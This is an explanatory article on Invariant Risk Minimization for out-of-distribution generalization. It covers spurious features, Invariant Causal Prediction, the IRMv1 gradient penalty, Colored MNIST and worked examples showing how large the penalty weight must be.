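# Invariant Risk Minimization: what it aims at, how its penalty works, and where it fails

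## Background: learning from several sources of data

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several known sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or countries. It aims to make a model rely only on relationships that hold in every source, in the hope that they will also hold in new sources. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). IRM is an approach to out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, which means performing well on data distributed differently from the training data.

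The usual example is telling cows from camels in pictures. Suppose that most pictures of cows in a dataset show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A neural network can then reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but this rule fails for a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues present this as a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported a similar failure in a real system. It tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. For cows in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, the service returned labels such as "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another, its most specific animal label was "mammal".

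Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Their classifier had an error of 19% at the camera sites that supplied its training data and 41% at new sites in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Lighting and camera type also change from site to site.

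Larger models still have this problem. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 picture questions containing a misleading cue, such as an umbrella held on a sunny day. All 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The 124 questions were developed from mistakes by GPT-4o, one of the models tested, so the scores show how badly a shortcut can mislead a model, not how often it does. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported that small open models still name objects that are absent from a picture because those objects usually appear with its background.

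### Risk, environments and the worst case

Some notation makes the problem precise. Let X be the input (the picture) and Y the target (the animal). An environment e is one source of data, with its own joint distribution of X and Y: a place, a period, an instrument, an experimental condition. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there,

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is a loss function such as squared error. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM): pool all the training data and pick the predictor with the lowest average loss. When future data come from the same mixture as the training data, this is an excellent rule. But nothing in it favours the cow over the grass. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the target changes between environments, and ERM will use such a feature whenever it lowers the average loss.

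Arjovsky and colleagues therefore set a different goal, the lowest possible risk in the worst environment:

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), taken over all environments e in E_all.

The set E_all is much larger than the set of training environments. It includes conditions that nobody has observed and some that nobody ever will. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of an environment in which someone has switched off the Sun.

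Choosing to take the maximum can reduce accuracy. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, point out that a model which ignores the background loses accuracy wherever cows do mostly stand on grass. The worst-case goal suits someone who does not know where the model will be used, or who cannot accept poor performance in the worst case.

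### Why shuffling hides the evidence

Suppose the cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. This difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue. Pooling equal numbers of cow pictures from each country and shuffling them hides the difference. Cows then stand on grass in about 85% of any random subset, and the association looks as steady as that between cows and their shape. Splitting the pooled pictures at random does not recover the difference, because both halves follow the same distribution.

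Machine-learning practitioners routinely shuffle data from different sources together before splitting it into training and test sets. MNIST, the best-known dataset of handwritten digits, is an example. Its digits came from the American standards institute NIST, which had collected its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students. *Cold Case* (2019) reports that the students' writing was substantially harder to read. MNIST's makers divided the students between the training and test sets, though *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) notes that no individual writer appears in both. A good score on MNIST therefore doesn't show whether a model trained only on the employees' digits can read the students' digits.

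IRM starts by keeping the data sources separate. Bottou (2019), in *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, described the starting point as several datasets that illustrate the same concept but have different biases. The separation must be meaningful. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable correlation.

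### What can change between environments

The joint distribution of inputs and targets factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y given X), and either factor can change from one source to another. In covariate shift, only P(X) changes. For example, pictures from a second country may include more taken at dusk, but any particular picture would get the same label in both countries. In the other case, P(Y given X) changes, so the same input requires a different prediction.

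Whether P(Y given the input) changes between data sources depends on what counts as the input. A careful annotator would label a whole photograph the same way in any source, so P(Y given the whole image) stays the same, but P(Y given the background colour) changes. A network that uses only the background colour can therefore become less accurate on a new source.

A structural equation model gives a finer description. It is a list of assignments, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes (its "parents") and an independent noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest alone, and each intervention produces a new environment. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, which they call Example 1:

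- X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the task is to predict Y by least squares from X1, X2 or both.

| Inputs used | Coefficients | At σ² = 10 | At σ² = 20 | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
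| X2 | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X1 has a coefficient that stays fixed, but it fits the training data by far the worst of the three. The problem is hard because X2 is a nearly clean copy of Y, so choosing a predictor by its training error favors one that uses X2.

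How much ERM uses it can be worked out by hand. Take the predictor aX1 + bX2. Substituting the assignments gives its squared error in an environment as

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

This is linear in σ², so averaging over the two environments is the same as setting σ² = 15, which gives a minimum at a = 1/16 and b = 15/16. ERM thus puts almost all its weight on the effect, X2. In a new environment with σ² = 0.1, its error is about 0.88, while the rule "predict X1" has an error of 0.1. If an intervention sets X2 to a million, ERM's predictions are off by more than 900,000, but the error of the X1 rule doesn't change. That rule is the only weighted sum of X1 and X2 with finite worst-case risk.

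The worst-case error of a predictor that uses only the causes of Y stays finite because Arjovsky and colleagues limit the allowed interventions. The causal graph must remain free of cycles, the expected value of Y given its parents must not change, and the variance of Y given its parents must stay within a finite range. If an intervention could change how Y depends on its cause X1, there would be no stable relationship for a predictor to learn.

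### Invariant Causal Prediction

The idea of finding causes by looking for stability is older than IRM. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned it into a statistical procedure, Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP). If environments differ through interventions on anything except Y, then the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. ICP searches for sets of variables with this property:

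1. For every subset of the observed variables, regress Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the same coefficients fit all environments and whether the residuals, the parts of Y left unexplained, have the same distribution in each. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares only the means and variances of the residuals.
3. Discard the subsets that fail, and report the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

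With tests at level α, the set of true causes passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the last step ensures that ICP reports only variables in that set, so ICP seldom reports a false cause. However, it often reports few causes or none. With a single environment, for example, the empty set passes, so ICP reports no variables.

ICP fails in Example 1 for another reason. The noise in Y differs between the two environments, so the residuals from the correct regression on X1 have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, and ICP rejects that regression. The residuals from the regression on X2 differ in variance by less than 3%, which a test on a modest sample would easily miss. Peters and colleagues assume that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment, so this failure doesn't contradict their theory. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to cover such cases because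 real data sources often differ in how noisy they are.

A more basic obstacle to using ICP on images is that individual pixels are not plausible causes. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to gene activity, where each variable can plausibly cause another. In photographs, the cow occupies different pixels each time, so no fixed subset of pixels represents the animal. ICP would have to test features instead, and someone would first have to extract them.

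Searching every subset would also be impractical with many variables, because p variables have 2^p subsets. That is about a million for 20 variables and roughly 10^236 for the 784 pixels of one MNIST digit. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the number of causes or screening the variables first, which helps when there are few true causes. But Gu and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard with just two environments and linear relationships, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

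### Robust optimization and matched features

Two other families of methods also use data from several sources and scale to deep networks. Robust optimization over environments minimizes the largest training risk instead of the average, sometimes after subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy one does not dominate. In Example 1, any weighted sum of the inputs has at least as much risk at σ² = 20 as at σ² = 10, so without baselines the method fits the noisier environment and gives X2 a weight of 0.952, slightly more than ERM does. Baselines do not change this much, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a robust solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and minimizing any such average here gives X2 a weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

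The approach can work well when the training data already contain the hard cases and someone has labelled them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds, usually matching the background to the bird's habitat. They grouped the 4,795 training pictures by bird type and background, and only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM to a near-perfect fit was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group. Minimizing the worst group's loss, with early stopping, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. The method could give more weight to the 56 pictures because they were in the training data and their backgrounds were recorded. When the sources are 80% and 90% grass and the background isn't recorded, there is no such group to give more weight to.

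The other family trains the features to have the same distribution in every source. In the standard version, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a second classifier is trained to predict from the features which source an example came from. The sign of that classifier's gradient is reversed before it reaches the feature layers, which pushes them towards features that reveal as little as possible about the source. In Example 1, however, the relation between X1 and Y is stable, but the distribution of X1 is not. The variance of X1 is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so even the causal feature does not meet the requirement. The variance of aX1 + bX2 is σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which is equal in both environments only if a and b are both zero, so the only linear feature that meets it carries no information.

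Matching features across data sources can force a classifier into errors when the sources have different proportions of labels. Suppose cows make up half the pictures in one country and nine tenths in another. If the features have the same distribution in both countries, a classifier that uses them must answer "cow" equally often in both, so its two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on the summed error. If the label distributions are further apart than the feature distributions, the sum is at least half the square of the difference between those two distances. Matching the features more closely then raises this bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that feature matching is "fundamentally flawed" when label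 distributions differ. When the difference is small, though, the bound is low and the damage may be slight.

Like ICP, IRM looks for stability across environments, but it uses features learned by a network instead of subsets of the given variables. It requires the best predictor on top of those features, rather than the residuals, to be the same in every environment.

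## The objective: one predictor that is optimal everywhere

IRM divides a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the final predictor w turns the features into a prediction, so the whole model is w(Φ(X)), written w∘Φ. In an image classifier, Φ could be every layer of the network except the last, and w the last layer. Arjovsky and colleagues call w∘Φ an invariant predictor across a set of environments if the same w has the lowest possible risk on top of Φ in each of them. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, write this as a set of inequalities:

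R_e(w∘Φ) ≤ R_e(v∘Φ), for every alternative final predictor v and every environment e in the set.

In other words, someone with unlimited data from just one of the environments could not improve on w without changing the features.

IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk:

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments,

subject to: w minimizes R_e(v∘Φ) over all functions v, in every training environment e.

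If the environments supply equal amounts of data, the first line alone is ERM. The second line makes this a two-level problem, because checking whether a pair of Φ and w satisfies the constraint means solving a minimization in each environment. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) still states the objective in this form and calls the problem non-convex and computationally hard. The trainable version of IRM replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty.

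### What the constraint means for the usual losses

Suppose that Φ gives the same value h for a group of inputs. Since w can be any function, one can choose its value at h without affecting its value anywhere else. So w is optimal in an environment exactly when, for each h, it gives the best single prediction for the examples there with Φ(X) = h. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, work out that prediction for two losses:

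- For squared error, it is the average target in the group, E[Y given Φ(X) = h].
- For cross-entropy with labels −1 and +1, it is the score log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), where m is the same average. The score rises strictly with m, so equal scores mean equal averages.

Either way, the same w can be optimal in two environments only if the averages agree, so Φ elicits an invariant predictor exactly when E[Y given Φ(X) = h] is the same in any two environments, for every h that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to physics, where a falling apple and an orbiting planet obey the same equation once they are described with the right variables.

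The restriction to values that occur in both environments matters because w can fit a single environment wherever h occurs only there. If every picture had the name of its camera printed in a corner, and Φ kept the name, no feature value would occur at two cameras, so Φ would satisfy the constraint however much it relied on the background.

The definition also cannot be satisfied when the features determine the label with certainty, because the score that minimizes cross-entropy is then infinite and no w attains the minimum. Kamath and colleagues fix this by requiring instead that, for every ε > 0, there is a single w whose risk is within ε of the lowest possible in every environment.

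The condition concerns only the average of Y given the features. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) calls this the minimal requirement, since some other methods require the whole distribution to stay the same. In Example 1, ICP rejects X1, the cause of Y, because the noise in Y differs between the environments. IRM accepts X1 because the average of Y given X1 is X1 in both. For a binary label, the average determines the whole distribution, so the two requirements are the same. Lopez-Paz accordingly writes the cross-entropy version as conditional independence, meaning that the environment adds no information about Y once Φ(X) is known.

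IRM's weaker requirement makes it harder to identify causes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) notes that when Φ only selects input variables and the loss is squared error, IRM's condition reduces to equal least-squares coefficients in all environments. More sets of variables may pass this test than a test of the full distribution, so concluding that a passing set contains the causes of Y requires stronger assumptions.

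### Why the objective also needs low risk

A predictor can be invariant but useless. If Φ maps every input to zero, w can only output a constant, and the constant that minimizes squared error is the average of Y. This representation is therefore invariant whenever that average is the same in all environments. For example, if half the animal pictures from every country show cows, a model that predicts a 50% probability of cow for every picture satisfies the constraint.

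Example 1 shows how the two parts of the objective work together. Take a single linear feature aX1 + bX2 and regress Y on it. The slope is

σ²(a + 2b) / (σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b²),

which is the same at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 or a = −2b. The first case is X1 itself, up to scale. The second is the feature X2 − 2X1, which is independent of Y, so the best prediction from it is zero. Both satisfy the constraint. The rule "predict X1" has a total risk of 10 + 20 = 30 and the zero prediction has 20 + 40 = 60, so IRM selects X1. Keeping both inputs as separate features fails the constraint, since their regression coefficients differ between the environments. ERM, which ignores the constraint, reaches a total of about 1.9. Here invariance multiplies the training error by 16.

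If the model is too simple, the useless predictor may be the only invariant one. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and its variance changes between environments. Among rules of the form cX, the best choice in every environment is c = 0, even though X determines Y completely. In such cases, they suggest lowering the weight on invariance, which brings the method closer to ERM.

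Choosing the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk can also fail to minimize the worst-case risk. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two inputs, here called A and B, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. Both 0.3A and 0.3B are invariant predictors, and no invariant predictor uses both inputs. The distribution of A never changes, but B is 0 more often in some environments than in others, and a B of 0 carries no information about the label. If B is 0 less than a third of the time in every training environment, IRM selects 0.3B. The loss of 0.3B (half the squared error) approaches 0.50 in an environment where B is nearly always 0, while the loss of 0.3A is 0.47 everywhere. The gap is small in this example, but it shows that an invariant predictor's risk can vary between environments.

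### The link to causes

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it extends to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues define the relevant new environments causally, as those that result from valid interventions. As before, a valid intervention creates no cycles, leaves the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y given those causes within a finite range. Under squared error, a change in that variance doesn't affect the best prediction from the causes. But if the variance were unlimited, every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk, and we couldn't use worst-case risk to rank them. Subtracting a suitable baseline from the risk in each environment would remove the need for this limit.

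Arjovsky and colleagues state without proof that three properties coincide across the set of all valid interventions. A predictor is invariant if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts the average of Y from the direct causes of Y alone. Part of this is immediate, because a fixed average of Y given its direct causes is the invariance condition with those causes as features. In the other direction, valid interventions can overwrite any variable except Y, so any predictor that relies on an effect of Y fails in some environment. These interventions also rule out useless predictors, such as always predicting zero in Example 1. That prediction is optimal at both training noise levels, but not after an intervention sets X1 to 5, which moves the average of Y to 5.

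The equivalence depends on the set of interventions being this large. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies what happens when only some variables can change. Suppose that in Example 1 the noise in Y always had variance 10, the equation for X2 never changed, and interventions altered only X1. The best predictor from both inputs would then be X1/11 + 10X2/11 in every environment. This predictor is invariant even though it uses X2, an effect of Y, and its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for X1 alone.

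Kühne and colleagues work with a set of variables called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that no intervention reaches (directly or through another effect of Y), and the other direct causes of those effects. They prove that in every environment, the risk of the best predictor from the stable blanket is no higher than that of the best predictor from the direct causes. So "invariant" means "causal" only when interventions can reach all the other variables, and a user who knows that interventions can't reach some effects does better to keep those effects as predictors.

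They also show that, when interventions are limited, an invariant predictor can do worse than one that is not invariant, even in the worst case. In their example, Y is the toss of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1. One effect of Y, S, is open to any intervention. A second effect, T, copies Y exactly when S is 0 and miscopies it with probability p when S is 1. Interventions on S therefore change the relation between T and Y across environments. This leaves the stable blanket empty, so the predictor based on it always predicts 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. But T differs from Y at most a fraction p of the time, and a rule that uses T and S has a squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. This is consistent with the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues, because the interventions they consider valid could also overwrite T.

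### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task in which they knew the spurious feature in advance. They made Colored MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST as follows:

1. Give each digit from 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0, and each digit from 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a color variable, flipping the copy with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
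4. Color the digit red if the color variable is 1 and green if it is 0.

A model that recognizes every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time in all three environments. A model that uses only color is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but 10% of the time at test, so minimizing training error favors color. The only evidence against color in the training data is that its accuracy differs between the two environments.

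In causal terms, the digit is a cause of the label and the color is an effect of it. Only the equation for the color changes, so all three environments result from valid interventions. The label-flipping rate of 0.25 has to be the same in all of them. If it were 0.1 in one environment, the average label of the digits from 5 to 9 would be 0.9 there and 0.75 elsewhere, and the digit's shape would no longer be an invariant feature. Being allowed to vary the noise in Y doesn't help with binary labels, because their variance can't change while their average stays fixed.

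### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label and two input bits, all of which are −1 or +1:

- Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability.
- X1, which stands for the digit, disagrees with Y with probability α.
- X2, which stands for the color, disagrees with Y with probability β.

The two kinds of disagreement are independent of each other. The value of α is the same in every environment, while β varies. This model generates the digit bit from the label, whereas Colored MNIST generates the label from the digit. Both orders give the same joint distribution, which is all the IRM objective depends on.

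In this example, α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 in the two training environments, as in Colored MNIST. There are only four possible inputs, so a representation is a way of grouping them, and it gives an invariant predictor if the average of Y in each group is the same in both environments. Grouping by color fails because the average when X2 = 1 is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Grouping by digit works because the average when X1 = 1 is 1 − 2α = 0.5 in both. Kamath and colleagues check every possible grouping and find just two invariant predictors, 0.5·X1 and the constant zero. The constant zero results from discarding the whole input, and also from recording only whether the two bits agree. The IRM solution is 0.5·X1 because it has the lower risk.

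The table compares it with the ERM solution, and with the best prediction in each environment for a model that uses both bits.

| X1 (digit) | X2 (color) | Best at β = 0.1 | Best at β = 0.2 | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.9286 | 0.8462 | 0.8889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1429 | −0.3077 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.1429 | 0.3077 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.9286 | −0.8462 | −0.8889 | −0.5 |

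The best predictions from both bits differ between the environments, so keeping both bits violates the constraint. ERM learns a compromise between these predictions. Its prediction always has the same sign as X2, so it matches the color when digit and color disagree. The IRM prediction always has the same sign as X1, the digit.

The next table gives the losses (half the squared error) in the two training environments and in a test environment where β = 0.9.

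| Predictor | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| IRM | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRM is stable at test but fits the training environments less well than ERM. Its average training loss is 0.375, compared with 0.218 for ERM, and its accuracy is 75%, compared with ERM's 90% and 80% in the two training environments. When the color reverses at test, IRM's loss stays at 0.375, while ERM misclassifies 90% of examples and its loss rises to 0.985, almost twice that of a model that always predicts zero.

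Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how far β is likely to move. The ERM predictor's loss rises linearly with β and passes the invariant predictor's loss of 0.375 at about β = 0.30. Below that, ERM has the lower loss, even in environments somewhat less favorable than any in the training data. Above about β = 0.43, ERM does worse than always predicting zero.

If β could take any value, no predictor would have a lower worst-case loss than 0.5·X1. At β = 0.5 the color is pure noise, so the best predictor uses the digit alone and has a loss of 0.375. The loss of 0.5·X1 is no higher in any other environment. The full IRM problem for the two-bit model has the same form of solution at other values of α. The linear version has the same solution as the full problem here, but a different and worse one at α = 0.1.

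## The penalty: from a constraint to a gradient

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the IRM constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can reduce along with the risk, which avoids solving a minimization in every environment. They derive this penalty in several stages and call the result IRMv1. As Kamath and colleagues note, other papers often call it just IRM, although it solves a different problem from the original IRM problem.

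### Measuring how far w is from optimal

The first stage turns the constraint into a cost:

minimize Σ [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)] over Φ and w, summing over the training environments.

Here D measures how far w is from the best final predictor on top of Φ in environment e. The penalty weight λ sets the trade-off between invariance and low training loss. When λ = 0, the problem is ERM. D should be zero when w is optimal, and it should change smoothly with Φ and w so that gradient descent can reduce it.

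Arjovsky and colleagues look for D in the simplest case, a linear w with squared error. The best w in an environment, written w_e, then solves the normal equations of least squares:

E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w_e = E[Φ(X)Y].

The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w_e, and Example 1 shows what is wrong with it. Take the representation (X1, cX2) and the final predictor w = (1, 0). This model predicts X1 whatever the value of c, which controls only how strongly X2 appears among the features. At c = 0 the representation has discarded X2 and the predictor is invariant. For any other c, the regression coefficients from Example 1 give

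w_e = (1/(σ² + 1), σ²/(c(σ² + 1))),

and the squared distance from w is

(σ²/(σ² + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

As c shrinks towards zero, this distance grows without limit, because least squares compensates for a smaller feature with a larger coefficient. At c = 0, the distance drops to zero. The invariant solution is therefore an isolated point surrounded by arbitrarily large values, and gradient descent from any other starting point makes c larger. For large c, the distance levels off at about 0.83 in one training environment and 0.91 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as approaching zero, which is roughly right here only if σ² is small. They also tried regularizing the regression heavily, but this did not solve the problem.

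Their remedy is to leave the normal equations unsolved and measure how badly w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖².

This is still zero exactly when w is optimal, but it contains no matrix inverse. In the example it equals c²σ⁴, which is 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second. Both are parabolas with a minimum at c = 0, so gradient descent now moves towards the invariant representation.

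### Fixing the final predictor

D_lin has a loophole because rescaling alone can shrink it. Multiplying every feature by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². At c = 1 in the example, the two penalties add up to 500, and rescaling with γ = 0.01 reduces that sum to 0.05.

The loophole exists because w can undo any invertible change to the features. This also means that one can fix w at any nonzero value in advance and learn only Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w and search for a representation on which that w is optimal in every environment. Shrinking the features now changes the predictions and therefore the risk term.

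One permissible choice is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which passes on the first feature and ignores the rest. One feature is enough when the final predictor is linear. Suppose w is the best linear predictor on top of a hundred features in every environment. Replace the hundred features with a single one, the prediction w∘Φ itself. The only linear change left is to multiply this prediction by a constant, which can't lower the risk in any environment because w could already have been rescaled in the same way. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for squared and logistic loss, linear predictors on any number of features allow the same set of solutions as a single multiplier.

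This restricted problem is called linear IRM. Every predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint also satisfies the linear one, but some predictors satisfy only the linear one. The next section discusses the consequences.

### Theorem 4 and its ellipsoids

When the representation is linear too, the whole model is a vector v of weights on the inputs. Theorem 4 of *Invariant Risk Minimization* then describes all the solutions. It assumes only that each risk R_e is convex and differentiable in v:

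v is a linear invariant predictor exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment.

To prove this, let v = Φᵀw, where Φ is now a matrix. If w is optimal, the derivative of the risk with respect to w, Φ∇R_e(v), must be zero. Taking its dot product with w gives v·∇R_e(v) = 0. For the converse, suppose v·∇R_e(v) = 0 and let the prediction v·X be the only feature. The derivative of the risk with respect to a multiplier on that feature is v·∇R_e(v) when the multiplier is 1. This is zero and the risk is convex, so a multiplier of 1 is optimal.

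The theorem requires only that scaling all the weights up or down together does not lower the risk, so the risk need not be at a minimum. In Example 1, the weights v = (1, 0) give the rule "predict X1". With squared error halved, the gradient of the risk there is (0, −σ²). ERM would lower the risk further by adding X2 to the predictor, but the gradient is perpendicular to v, so the condition holds.

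For squared error, each environment's condition is a quadratic equation in v, and its solutions form an ellipsoid. The invariant predictors are the points where the ellipsoids of all the training environments meet. In Example 1, with weights a on X1 and b on X2, the ellipsoids are ellipses in a plane:

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0.

This can hold at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracketed term and b² are both zero. Then b = 0 and a² = a, so the two ellipses meet at (1, 0), the causal rule, and at (0, 0), the rule that always predicts zero.

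Every such ellipsoid passes through v = 0, because multiplying a prediction of zero leaves it unchanged. The risk term therefore still has to rule this solution out. The penalty also isn't convex. It is zero at both solutions in Example 1, but for the rule halfway between them, "predict half of X1", the penalties are 6.25 and 25 (again with halved squared error). A convex function that is zero at two points can't be positive between them. Because the penalty isn't convex, where training ends can depend on where it starts.

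### IRMv1 and its formulas

With w fixed at the number 1, the violation of the normal equations is simply the derivative of the risk with respect to w, at least when the loss is half the squared error. A derivative makes sense for other losses too, so Arjovsky and colleagues use it as the general definition. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and the IRMv1 problem is

minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·(d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²] over Φ.

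The number w is a dummy that stays fixed during training. It exists only so that we can differentiate the risk with respect to it. If the model has several outputs, w multiplies all of them.

In IRMv1 as defined here, a zero derivative is equivalent to optimality when the loss is convex, because the dummy w only rescales the final output and a convex loss is convex in that scale, however complicated Φ is. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also treats the two conditions as equivalent for convex losses. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, object that a zero derivative is necessary but not sufficient, because the risk of a deep network is usually non-convex in the final predictor and the derivative also vanishes at a maximum. Their objection applies when w includes nonlinear layers.

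For the common losses, one can write the penalty out. Let f be the model's output Φ(X). With half the squared error, the derivative of ½E[(wf − Y)²] at w = 1 is E[f² − fY], so the penalty in an environment is

(E[f² − fY])².

For logistic loss with labels 0 and 1, the model's probability for label 1 is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where σ is the logistic function and no longer a noise level. The derivative for one example is (σ(f) − Y)f, a standard result that *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) also uses, and the penalty is

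(E[f·(σ(f) − Y)])².

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) covers both cases with one condition, E[fY] = E[fσ(f)], where σ(f) is just f for squared error. The left side averages the true labels, weighted by the model's output, and the right side averages the predicted labels with the same weights. A negative derivative means the model is underconfident in that environment and larger outputs would lower its loss, while a positive one means it is overconfident there.

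### How large λ has to be

The two-bit model shows how the penalty compares in size with the risk. Take α = 0.25 and training environments β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, as before, with the squared error halved. The ERM predictor is about 0.29·X1 + 0.60·X2. Its derivatives follow from the formula above:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| E[f²] | 0.581 | 0.547 |
| E[fY] | 0.624 | 0.504 |
| Derivative | −0.042 | +0.042 |
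| Penalty | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Best multiplier | 1.07 | 0.92 |

The derivatives cancel because ERM has already found the best scale for the pooled data. Color is more reliable in the first environment than in the pool, so the ERM predictor is slightly underconfident there and slightly overconfident in the second. Correcting the scale would lower the loss by less than 0.002 in either environment. The penalty reflects only this small gain, even though the predictor fails badly when the correlation between color and label reverses.

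The ERM predictor's two penalties total about 0.0036, and its total risk is 0.436. The invariant predictor, 0.5·X1, has a total risk of 0.750 and no penalty. The IRMv1 objective is lower for the invariant predictor only if λ times 0.0036 exceeds the difference in risk, 0.314, so λ must exceed about 87. The same calculation for Example 1 gives about 82.

Passing that threshold doesn't make the invariant predictor the best one, since a compromise between the two can beat both. Minimizing the objective for the two-bit model at several values of λ gives:

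| λ | Weight on digit | Weight on color | Total training risk | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.436 | 0.985 |
| 87 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.498 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.661 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.739 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.375 |

As λ increases, accuracy recovers before the loss does. Once λ passes about 40, the digit has a larger weight than color and decides every classification, so accuracy in the test environment rises from 10% to 75%. At λ = 87, however, color still has enough weight to keep the test loss above 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero. For large λ, the weight on color is roughly 105/λ, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

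Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain this slow decline in a linear model. When a shortcut's weight is near zero, using the shortcut reduces the risk by an amount proportional to the weight, while the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the square of the weight. For a small enough weight, the reduction in risk is always larger than the penalty, so a finite λ shrinks a learned shortcut without removing it. Some other methods penalize the model's parameters in a way that removes a shortcut at a finite penalty strength.

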